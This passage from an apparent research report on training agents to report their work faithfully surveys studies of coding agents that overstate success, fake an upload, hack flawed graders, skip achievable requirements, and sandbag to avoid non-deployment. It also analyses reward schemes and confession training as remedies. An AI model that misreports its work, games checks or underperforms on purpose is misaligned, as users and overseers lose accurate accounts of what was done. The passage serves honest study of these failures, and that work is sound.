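These were artificial obstacles, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* instead examined SWE-chat conversations. The researchers collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, and sorted 339 such claims into four categories. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

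| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Reporting a form as finished when some of its fields were unchanged |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Reporting 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Presenting an untested guess about silent audio as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Crediting an edit to the wrong part of the interface |

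In 110 of the 235 claims that overstated success, the agent said the work was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, the software failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate step, such as a passing build, as proof that a feature worked. The agents had usually done real work, so a user who checked for signs of activity would have found edits, builds and passing tests. Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with each false report.

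The 69.3% figure describes errors that users noticed and agents conceded. Users are probably more likely to discover an overstated success than a wrong explanation, because they try the feature and it fails. To measure how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers separately checked a sample of 435 work reports against the preceding record. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. Not all of these claims concern an unmet requirement, so the share of reports that hide a gap in the work is lower.

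Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from its own staff. It classed 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively, as severe, because the agent's conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, as when untested code went live. The two figures near one third come from the same collection of conversations, so they aren't independent evidence. The much lower rate among Transluce's staff suggests that how often agents oversell depends heavily on who uses them and for what. Transluce also notes that a judge has to check an entire transcript to catch a lie by omission, so it probably missed some.

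Users have complained about the same behaviour. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported when delegating work to agents, and 10.3% of the reports involve an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. People rarely write in about agents that report accurately, so this figure doesn't show how often agents misreport.

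### OverclaimBench

The file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, which the payoff argument drew on earlier, provides the most controlled measurement. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks:

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
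| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief | 519 | 3 |

Nothing blocked the agents, and the files for every task fitted in the context window of each commercial model. Each of the 12 models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program checked the transcript to see which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as covered if even one line unique to that file had reached the model. For each incomplete run, a judge model then decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review:

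| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap omitted | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agent misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, either by omission or by explicitly claiming too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported reading all 240 in full. Agents that claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

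The judge's labels seem reliable. It judged each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a message was an omission or an overclaim. The rates may not apply to other work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Models also mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 59.0%. But Grok did not mention the gap in another 65.9%, which Opus never did, so Grok misled the user more often overall. A grader that penalised only false statements would therefore favour an agent that omits gaps.

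Helping the agents do more of the work did not make their reports more honest. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation to subagents, which are additional copies of an agent that each do part of the job. Requiring delegation raised the average share of files covered from 86.9% to 97.3%, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. A main agent that sees only its subagents' summaries may not know what they skipped, though the experiment didn't test this.

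### Honest reports of poor work

The runs in which the agent admitted a gap missed the most defects (76.8%), but Smyth and colleagues count them as honest. Their test only compares the work the agent reported with the work in its transcript, so nobody has to guess the agent's intentions or assess the review itself. A user who knows that a review was partial also won't take the absence of reported defects to mean there are none. If poor work counted against honesty, the score would confuse weak agents with deceptive ones.

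Admissions were especially common in the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. This raises the pooled figure of 76.8%, so that figure shouldn't be read as evidence that honest agents work less carefully.

But the measure leaves out several things that matter for rewarding reports, including effort and how useful the admission is. An agent that opened one file, stopped and said so would count as honest in every run, even though it could have read the rest. A vague mention of a sweep also counts the same as an exact list of unread proofs.

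The measure also doesn't show how carefully the agent read. Of the runs that covered every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Some agents that had opened a defective proof reported that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. The coverage label can't detect such false statements about the quality of the check.

OverclaimBench can't test whether an agent identifies an obstacle correctly, because nothing blocked its agents. Guo and colleagues blocked theirs, but when a tool was broken, their judge accepted any mention of the failure or any disclosure of where the answer came from. An agent could pass without telling the user what would fix the problem.

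## How much credit a report should earn

Under graded credit, honest and silent partial delivery of the export task both score 0.8, while a faked upload averages 0.86. Report credit, written $h$, is an extra reward for accurately reporting one unmet requirement. If $h$ is too small, faking the upload still earns more reward on average than admitting that it failed. If $h$ is too large, the agent can earn more by reporting a requirement as unmet than by trying to meet it. A simple model gives the range of $h$ that avoids both problems. The model was made for this reference and is not a published result, and it leaves out much of what happens in training.

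### Two bounds on report credit

An agent can try to meet a requirement of weight $w$, skip it and report it as unmet, or fake it. Trying lowers the agent's reward by $c$, for instance through a penalty on time or tokens, and succeeds with probability $p$. Faking has no such deduction and passes with probability $q$, but a rejected fake earns nothing for this requirement. The grader gives credit $h$ for a report that the requirement is unmet, but it can't determine whether the agent could have met it.

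If the requirement is impossible, an honest report earns $h$ and a fake earns $q\,w$ on average. Honest reporting therefore beats faking when

$$h > q\,w$$

If the requirement is achievable, skipping it earns $h$. Trying earns $w$ with probability $p$, and an agent that fails can still report the failure truthfully and earn $h$. Trying beats skipping when

$$p\,w + (1-p)\,h - c > h, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad h < w - \frac{c}{p}$$

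Some graders give no credit after a failed attempt, perhaps because the attempt used up the budget for writing a report or left half-finished work that counts as an error. The upper bound then tightens to $h < p\,w - c$.

For the upload, let $w = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, and suppose that an agent with working credentials would have $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.02$. Then $h$ must lie between 0.06 and 0.16, or between 0.06 and 0.08 under the tighter rule. The table shows what each choice earns on average for this requirement:

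| Report credit $h$ | Fake it | Report it without trying | Try, and report a failure | Try, with nothing for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.115 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

With $h = 0.1$, honest partial delivery of the export task scores 0.9, which is now more than the faked upload, which still averages 0.86. With $h = 0.18$, honest delivery scores 0.98, but an agent that could have uploaded the files now scores higher by not trying.

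If the grader accepts 85% of fakes, the lower bound rises to 0.17, above the upper bound of 0.16, and no value of $h$ works. In general, a suitable $h$ exists only if $q < 1 - c/(p\,w)$, or $q < p - c/w$ under the tighter rule. In the example these limits are 0.8 and 0.4, so the grader has to catch more than 20% of fakes under the looser rule and more than 60% under the tighter one. For a harder upload with $p = 0.2$, even the looser rule needs a grader that catches more than half. Report credit therefore depends on a grader that catches most fakes, especially for hard requirements, which an agent has the most incentive to skip.

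Both bounds grow with $w$, so $h$ should be a fraction of each requirement's weight rather than the same for every requirement. A credit of 0.1 suits an upload worth 0.2, but if a requirement is worth 0.05, the report would earn twice as much as the work.

### Why the lower bound rises during training

The formal model treats $q$ as fixed, but during training the agent learns which fakes pass. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of responses that a flawed grader accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. If the grader accepted all the correct responses, it accepted about 56% of the wrong ones before training and 99% afterwards. Each run had only 320 responses, and the starting model already exploited the grader often, but the same thing happened with all five random seeds.

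A designer who measures $q$ before training and sets $h$ just above $q\,w$ can therefore expect faking to earn more than honest reporting later. With $w = 0.2$, setting $h = 0.1$ prevents this until $q$ reaches 0.5, while $h = 0.07$ prevents it only until $q$ reaches 0.35.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, concludes that a model can exploit a systematic error only if it can find the input that triggers it. It also describes a model that could modify its grader. The model's early attempts to cheat failed and it returned to honest work, but it later cheated successfully, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. An impossible requirement offers no legitimate reward unless the grader gives credit for honest reports, so giving that credit may also make models less inclined to search for exploits.

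A designer can lower $q$ by checking accepted work a second time. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) runs a stronger, more expensive check on some of the responses that a weak grader has passed. If the strong check exposes a fake, the trainer gives it either the same reward as an ordinary failure or a reward as far below that as a pass is above it. For the upload, auditing half of the accepted claims with a reliable check would cut $q$ from 0.85 to 0.425 and the lower bound from 0.17 to 0.085.

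With the penalty, the agent loses $w$ for every fake the grader catches, so faking earns $q\,w - (1-q)\,w$ on average. At $q = 0.85$ this is 0.14, which reopens a narrow gap below 0.16. At $q = 0.3$ it is negative, so faking is a losing choice even without report credit. But the grader must not apply the penalty to honest failures. The final message helps the grader tell these apart from fakes, because an agent that claims the upload is done and fails the strong check has made a false claim, whatever it intended.

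### When skipping takes over

An upper bound that holds on average can still fail in training, because standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose one rollout skips the upload, says so and earns $h$, while seven others try, fail and earn nothing. The skipping rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 whether $h$ is 0.1 or 0.001. If attempts succeed one time in ten, seven attempts all fail 48% of the time. Giving reported failures $h$ as well doesn't fully solve this, because the skipping rollout is still ahead by whatever trying subtracts from the reward, and GRPO magnifies that small gap too.

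Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found the same effect when they combined a reward for correct answers with an easier one. In one experiment, the easier reward went to any negative answer, although only about 5% of the right answers were negative. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for this reward on a small Qwen model. Every run ended with nearly all answers negative and 2% to 3% of answers correct, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. Lower weights only delayed this result.

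Dividing by the spread can also favour attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that it would have done so for one of their models, which succeeded 77% of the time. At that rate, many groups contain no failures, so the division instead magnifies any small advantage of success over the unchecked answer.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw skipping take over completely when a small network moved through a maze. Reaching the goal earned 1, retreating to a safe square earned a fixed smaller amount, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. The safe square was always easy to reach, but the goal was reachable too. With a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, both GRPO and RLOO taught the network within a few updates to retreat every time. In further RLOO runs, every reward of 0.3 or more had the same result, 0.1 eliminated retreats, and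 0.2 preserved some success, which soon stopped improving.

They found that RLOO learned a useful policy when the reward for retreating was below the network's success rate. This condition is the tighter upper bound with $w = 1$ and no cost of trying. They also proved that updates to a policy shrink towards zero as it gets close to always choosing one outcome. An agent that has learned to skip everything will therefore rarely recover, even if the designer later lowers $h$.

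Their remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with the objective

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log P(\text{no error})$$

where $c$ is now the value of falling back, between 0 and 1. The logarithms make the update large when success becomes rare. Take $c = 0.4$ and a group of eight with one success, five fallbacks and two errors. Subtracting the group's mean from ordinary rewards gives each fallback +0.025, so the update reinforces it. GracefulRL gives it −0.058. If the group contains no success at all, GracefulRL reinforces the fallbacks. So it mostly teaches the model to give up on tasks where no rollout succeeded. On the game Minesweeper, where RLOO produced an agent that never finished a board, GracefulRL raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%, compared with training that paid nothing for stopping safely, and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%.

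The agent could not fake success in any of these tasks. If fakes can pass, the logarithm encourages faking on an impossible requirement, because the only "successes" there are fakes. A short calculation shows that the objective is highest on such a requirement when the agent fakes a share $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of the time and reports honestly otherwise. With $c = 0.5$ and $q = 0.3$ this share is 71%, whereas a plain reward of 0.5 for reporting would make faking unprofitable. Many groups would contain no successful fake, which should weaken the effect, but GracefulRL is still risky without a very reliable grader.

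### Over-reporting

Skipping is one form of over-reporting, in which an agent reports a gap that doesn't exist or that it could have closed. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, measured how much a penalty reduces it. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a further 0.7 if a second model confirmed that the explanation named the missing information. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 and "I don't know" cost the model a penalty:

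| Penalty for a false "I don't know" | Accuracy on answerable questions | False "I don't know" | Correct refusals on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The model made fewer correct refusals but far fewer false ones. A complete and accurate explanation earned as much as a right answer, so $h = w$ in this report's notation. That works only because the trainer knew which questions were answerable and could directly penalize skipping them. Designers of agent tasks could know this too if they built each task in two versions, for instance one with the partner's credentials and one without.

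Without such labels, a trainer can estimate difficulty from the model's own results. *TIAR* (2026) starts from a common scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this scheme, abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, however hard the questions are overall. *TIAR* instead ties the reward for abstaining to the model's success rate on that question. With a similar approach, a report that the upload was impossible would earn little if half of a group's attempts at it had succeeded. Fakes that pass would distort this by making an impossible upload look achievable, which would lower the credit for honest reports.

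An agent can also over-report by hedging. Suppose it fakes the upload and adds that it couldn't confirm the files had arrived. If the grader gives $w$ when the check passes and $h$ when it fails but the message mentions a problem, this earns $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.13$, more than the 0.1 for an honest report. The designer can prevent this by making the message binding, so that a requirement reported as unmet or unverified earns $h$ whatever the check shows. An agent that thinks its upload worked with probability $s$ should then claim success only if $s\,w > h$, or $s > h/w$, which is 50% here. C. K. Chow derived a similar rule in 1970 for when a classifier should decline to answer. Penalizing false claims raises the threshold, to 75% if the penalty is $w$.

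An agent rewarded per report could also inflate its reward by splitting one missing upload into "not connected", "not transferred" and "not confirmed" and earning $h$ for each. A fixed list of requirements, with at most one reward for each, prevents this.

Even without training, permission to stop can lead to too much stopping. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control. The agent must run checks along the way, such as whether a measuring instrument is reliable, and skip any analysis that depends on a failed check. When the instructions said that a justified early stop counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions rose from 23% to 79% at failed checks but fell from 82% to 67% at points where it should have continued. Most other models changed less, and twelve of the thirteen stayed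 below 50% at failed checks.

### An unchecked "this cannot be done"

*Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), whose experiments with buggy programs and logic puzzles tested the payoff argument earlier, also helps to set $h$. The models kept making attempts in every run where $p\,r/b$, the average reward for an attempt divided by the certain reward for the unchecked verdict, was above 1.

In report credit, an unchecked "this cannot be done" replaces the bluff, so $b$ is $h$. The reward $r$ for a successful attempt is the requirement's weight $w$, and the condition becomes $p\,w > h$. This is again the tighter upper bound, with the effort of trying left out. "This cannot be done" sounds more modest than calling a buggy program correct, but training reinforces both because they earn a guaranteed reward without a check. A faked upload doesn't correspond to $b$, since it earns $w$ only if the grader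 accepts it. The experiments also gave no reward for failed attempts, so they provide little evidence about graders that give $h$ for an honest report of failure.

One of their settings closely resembles report credit. A model solving grade-school maths problems gained one point for each right answer, lost $\lambda$ points for each wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". Adding $\lambda$ to all three rewards doesn't change how they compare, and makes $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$. The model was right 70% of the time, so "I don't know" should earn more on average when $\lambda$ exceeds $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3. At a $p\,r/b$ of 0.78, both runs ended with the model saying "I don't know" to almost every problem, though all of them had answers. At 0.94, one run kept answering.

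Making $h$ as small as the lower bound allows keeps $p\,w/h$ high, but Bottman and Oblomkov found that a high ratio also does harm. From measurements taken before training two code models, they predicted that the harm would start at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the models labeled correct programs correct about as often after training (79% and 78%) as before it (80% and 74%). At a ratio of 3, these rates fell to 13% and 30% within 40 steps and recovered only to 45% and 52% by step 100, so the models still labeled about half of the correct programs buggy.

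This happens because an update on one task also changes the model's answers to others. Rewarding "buggy" heavily on buggy programs makes the model more likely to say it about correct ones. Similarly, if $h$ is very low compared with $p\,w$, a model could learn to attempt everything, including impossible tasks. The opposite pull comes from tasks on which the unchecked answer is right, and it is strongest early in training. When training mixes possible and impossible tasks, reinforcing "this cannot be done" where it is true could therefore cause a wave of skipping, even when $h$ is within its bounds.

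In the upload example, the tighter range for $h$, 0.06 to 0.08, gives ratios of about 1.7 to 1.25, all below 2.2. That is mildly reassuring, but 2.2 depends on how strongly updates spill over between tasks in those two models. For one model trained on logic puzzles, the predicted ceiling was about 4.

### Generous, then cut

Bottman and Oblomkov also propose a schedule for training a model under a reward that would normally make it bluff. The trainer first rewards attempts generously, with a ratio well above 1, so that the model keeps attempting tasks and gets better at them. Once its success rate is high enough to put the ratio above 1 under the intended reward, the trainer lowers the reward to the intended level.

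They tested this on logic puzzles, starting from a model that succeeded in 66% of its attempts. Under a reward with a ratio of 0.92, the share of honest answers fell to between 4% and 15%, then rose to end between 20% and 47%. They then trained the same starting model in a first phase that rewarded only answers the checker accepted, which raised its success rate to 77%. This raised the ratio to 1.07 under the same final reward, and the share of honest answers never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. Both results held for three seeds, but all the runs with the added phase started from one improved model.

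Being generous to attempts means starting with a small report credit $h$ and raising it later. Suppose a requirement has $w = 0.2$, $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.3$, and failures earn nothing. A credit of 0.1 would leave a good margin if $q$ rises, but attempts at first earn only $pw = 0.08$ on average, so the agent would skip the requirement. Training could start at $h = 0.07$ and move to 0.1 once the success rate has passed 50%.

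The first phase can't be as generous as in the puzzles, because $h$ has to stay above $q\,w$ or the model will learn to fake. This limits the starting ratio to $p\,w/(q\,w) = p/q$, here about 1.3. If fakes pass more often than honest attempts succeed, the ratio is below 1 and the schedule can't start. The trainer would first have to improve the grader or begin with easier tasks.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

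So far the grader has added report credit to the credit for finished work. It could combine them in other ways. Let $W$ be the weighted share of requirements that pass, and let $T$ be 1 if the final message gives an accurate account of every requirement and 0 otherwise. A fake that the grader accepts gets $W = 1$ and $T = 1$, and a fake that it catches gets $W = 0.8$ and $T = 0$. With $q = 0.3$, the endings of the export task score as follows, where the agent that gives up lists all five requirements as not done:

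| Rule | Honest partial delivery | Faked upload, on average | Silent partial delivery | Giving up with an accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: $W$ plus 0.1 for each reported gap | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average of $W$ and $T$ | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Product of $W$ and $T$ | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean of $W$ and $T$ | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate: $W$, or 0 after a caught false claim | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |

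The average is the worst of these, because an agent that does nothing and says so outscores one that silently finishes four parts. Training on a sum of unlike rewards also tends to drift towards whichever is easiest to earn. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, added up rewards for accuracy, format and length on maths problems with equal weights. In five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A truthful report is often easier to produce than finished work, so a large $h$ could have the same effect. *GDPO* (2026) describes another weakness of sums under GRPO. In a group of two, if one rollout earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both.

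The product gives no extra reward for a report, so it doesn't encourage skipping, but an agent that hides a gap loses the credit for all its finished work. Honest delivery beats the faked upload as long as $q$ is below 0.8. But this protection weakens when less of the work is finished, and if none of a task is achievable, an honest report scores 0 and faking wins again. Early in training, if the model hardly ever writes adequate reports, almost all its real work also scores 0, and a fake that passes may be the only rollout in the group with any reward.

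Li, Woo and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. They took the minimum of a correctness reward and a reward for answers under 200 tokens, which equals the product when both rewards are either 0 or 1. Short correct solutions existed, but their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to guess first, giving bare answers of nine tokens. It solved 21.9% of problems within four tries, compared with 63.4% when trained on correctness alone.

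A harmonic mean also falls to 0 if any component is 0, but it is more lenient when one is merely low. *DMAIC-Bench* uses one for its overall score:

$$R = \text{HM}(R_m, P_m, F_n, A_r)\,(1-U)\,I$$

HM stands for the harmonic mean. Its four components are the share of necessary analyses that the agent ran, the share of its analyses that were necessary, the accuracy of its numbers, and its decisions about whether to continue. $U$ is a penalty for violating statistical assumptions, and $I$ is a gate that sets the score to 0 if the agent used withheld data. An agent that stops for a good reason gets credit for the valid steps it took before stopping. The benchmark also scores the honesty of the written report, but leaves that score out of $R$.

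Peng and colleagues recalculated the scores with 11 other formulas, including an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean and a minimum. The leader and the top three stayed the same each time, and no model moved by more than two places. This is good evidence that the choice of formula hardly matters for ranking finished models on this benchmark. The finding doesn't carry over to training, where the model adapts to the formula, as experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues show.

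Their own solution is a gate that pays the easier reward only if the answer is correct:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

Here $R_P$ is 1 for a correct answer, $R_A$ is 1 for a short one, and $\lambda$ is the weight of brevity. With this gate, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems within four tries and wrote answers 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Report credit can't use the gate in this form, because a rule that credited a report only if the requirement was met would never credit an honest report that it was unmet.

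The gate has to work the other way round, so that a false claim cancels the credit for work. Adding a small report credit, say 0.05, raises honest partial delivery to 0.85, which puts it above silent delivery. The lower bound no longer restricts $h$, which only has to make reporting better than silence and can stay far below the point where skipping becomes worthwhile. But the gate also punishes honest mistakes. Suppose an agent has uploaded the files but isn't sure they arrived. Claiming success earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while reporting the upload as unverified earns 0.85 either way. The agent should claim success only if it is more than 85% sure, so the company will sometimes have to ask the partner about files that arrived safely.

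## Scoring the report separately from the work

A sum, a product or a gate combines the work and the report into a single number, which an agent can raise by improving one and worsening the other. A trainer can avoid this by keeping two scores, a task score that depends only on what the agent did and a report score that depends only on whether the final message is accurate.

The score for the work and the score for the report cannot replace each other. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that pushed a real fix and reported that it was "already on that PR", but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A test of the fix would pass without detecting the false claim. Conversely, an agent that fails at everything can still report its failure accurately.

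### Three reports on the same work

The same paper proposes a test for any scoring scheme. The evaluator keeps the record of the work fixed and writes an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report about it. All three should get the same task credit but different report scores. The over-hedged report matters because a score that only penalises false claims favours saying less. For example, one agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but one of them, a chart button, had received only the supporting code. A faithful correction keeps the other locations and flags the button. Withdrawing the whole claim avoids the error but hides real progress.

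In the export task, suppose the agent has finished four parts and has no password for the upload. The overstated message is "All five parts are complete." The faithful one reports four parts as finished and the upload as impossible without credentials. The over-hedged one explains the failed upload but adds that the agent can't vouch for any of the other four parts. It is also worth including silent partial delivery. The paper doesn't prescribe a formula for the report score, and three simple ones give very different results:

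| Final message | Task credit | 1 if no claim is false | Share of the five parts described correctly | Average over finished and unmet parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Faithful | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Over-hedged | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Silent | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The first formula detects only the overstated message. *MCAIR* (2026), a method for detecting false completion reports, similarly covers only reports that overstate the work, not overly cautious ones. That is reasonable for an alarm, but an agent trained on such a score could hedge everything without penalty. Anthropic notes the same gap in lie detectors, which score only what a model asserts, so a model can conceal much without asserting anything false.

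The second formula rewards overstatement, because four of the five claims are true. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. With one part missing out of twenty, a report that "everything is complete" would score 0.95.

The third formula averages the share of finished parts that the message reports as finished and the share of unmet parts that it reports as unmet. A claim that everything is complete then scores 0.5, however long the task is. A designer who considers a false claim worse than silence can subtract an extra penalty for false claims.

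Evaluators can publish both scores. Training is harder, because GRPO normally gives each rollout one advantage, and adding the two scores would bring back the problem of how much credit the report should get. The trainer can instead apply each score to a different part of the text, so that the task score updates the model's actions and the report score updates only the report. An admission must also never lower the task score. If the grader gives a rollout 1 because it accepts a faked upload, and admitting the fake would cut the score to 0.8, the agent loses 0.2 by being honest.

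### How confessions work

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method of this kind, called confessions, in December 2025. As OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes it, training goes as follows:

1. The model does its task and writes its answer, which earns the usual reward for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
2. A system message then asks the model for a confession about that answer.
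3. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether it satisfied each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is, and whether it covers the uncertainties.
5. This second reward applies only to the confession. Nothing in the confession can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

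Suppose the export agent faked the upload with a script that copies the files to a local folder, and the grader accepted it. An accurate confession would list the upload as an instruction the agent did not follow and point to the line of the script that copies the files. The rollout would keep its task score, and the confession would earn a separate reward. Denying the fake would not change the task score, but it would risk the confession reward.

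A model could still try to fool the judge of its confession, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth will usually be easier. In their example, a model can solve a programming problem honestly 10% of the time, but a hack gets past the grader 50% of the time, so hacking earns more reward on the main task. In the confession, even if denying the hack would also fool the judge half the time, admitting it earns more reward as long as the judge can verify the admission more than half the time. That is likely, because the model only has to show how it hacked the test, and the judge only has to check that.

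### Results of OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then evaluated it on tests that differed from its training tasks and were designed to provoke misbehaviour such as hacking, hallucination and ignoring instructions. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This is defined as a share of all responses, so the model must have left a larger share of its failures unconfessed. If it had broken an instruction in 30% of its responses, it would have failed to confess in about one in seven of those cases.

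The most informative experiment deliberately used a weak judge. The model had to write texts where each sentence had a prescribed number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the prescribed number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the true count, and the judge increasingly accepted this. A stronger evaluator found that the answers became less accurate. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak judge graded them, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had missed the word counts.

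Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the untrained model already made few false confessions. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name the misbehaviour and list it as a broken instruction. The untrained model had more often said it was unsure.

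Results got worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Confessions may therefore show what a model did more reliably than why it did it. A report on unmet requirements mostly needs only what the model did, though a model that invents an obstacle ("I had no network access") is also giving a false reason.

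Most of the other failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An export agent that believes its upload worked won't confess that it failed, however well the trainer rewards honesty. Confessions also stayed accurate when the model answered without written reasoning, so their accuracy doesn't seem to depend on it.

### The user may still read the overclaim

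A confession comes after the answer and only on request, so it goes to the developer. The company that asked for the export tool still reads the final message, which may falsely say that the files are on the partner's server. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions surface bad behaviour without preventing it. Faking the upload also still scores higher on the task than honest delivery, averaging 0.86 against 0.8, and the agent can now collect the confession reward as well.

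The developer can use confessions to repair the training environment. If many rollouts contain confessions that the grader accepts a local copy as an upload, the developer can fix the grader for future training. This lowers the undetected-fake rate $q$ without taking reward away from those rollouts.

Training the confession might also make the final message more honest, but the evidence is weak. In the word-count experiment, the answers became more deceptive while the confessions improved. Two other projects trained models to report on themselves. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 770 examples in which it admitted factual errors, and the model then also admitted to hidden objectives when questioned. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to give honest self-reports in ordinary replies, which raised its average honesty from 27% to 52% across five new settings, including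 three in which they had trained the model to lie.

Comparing these projects suggests two conditions for the effect. First, training has to include cases where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. The training in *Spilling the Beans* also made the model give wrong answers about half the time before admitting them. A later run without the wrong answers had almost no effect on the tests, probably because the model was already honest when asked that kind of question. Second, setting a channel apart isn't enough to make it honest. Wang and colleagues also trained a specially marked block of text that was rewarded only for honesty. This worked no better than training the ordinary replies to be honest, and the block contained the same lies as the replies.

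This makes OpenAI's results harder to interpret. Its researchers found no intentional omissions in the untrained model's confessions either, so the gains in the general tests may come from the model becoming more thorough rather than more honest. They reply that the word-count experiment did create a natural temptation to deceive. But they didn't train a model in that setting without confession training, so it's unclear how much its confessions would have improved anyway, since a model that learns a hack might also get better at describing it.

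*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the report from the work further. It puts the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its normal work. Training the persona therefore can't damage the model's performance, but it also can't make the final message more honest.

For partly achievable tasks, the simplest approach is to apply the report score to the final message that the user reads. The task grader would score only the end state. A second judge would score the message only for accuracy, without the usual rewards for sounding helpful or confident, since those can favor overclaiming. The confessions experiments didn't test this arrangement.

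Asking a model for a confession also reveals that its honesty is about to be graded, and a reward-seeking model of the kind Højmark and colleagues studied may be honest only then. Scoring ordinary final messages avoids giving the model this cue.

### When the judge can be fooled

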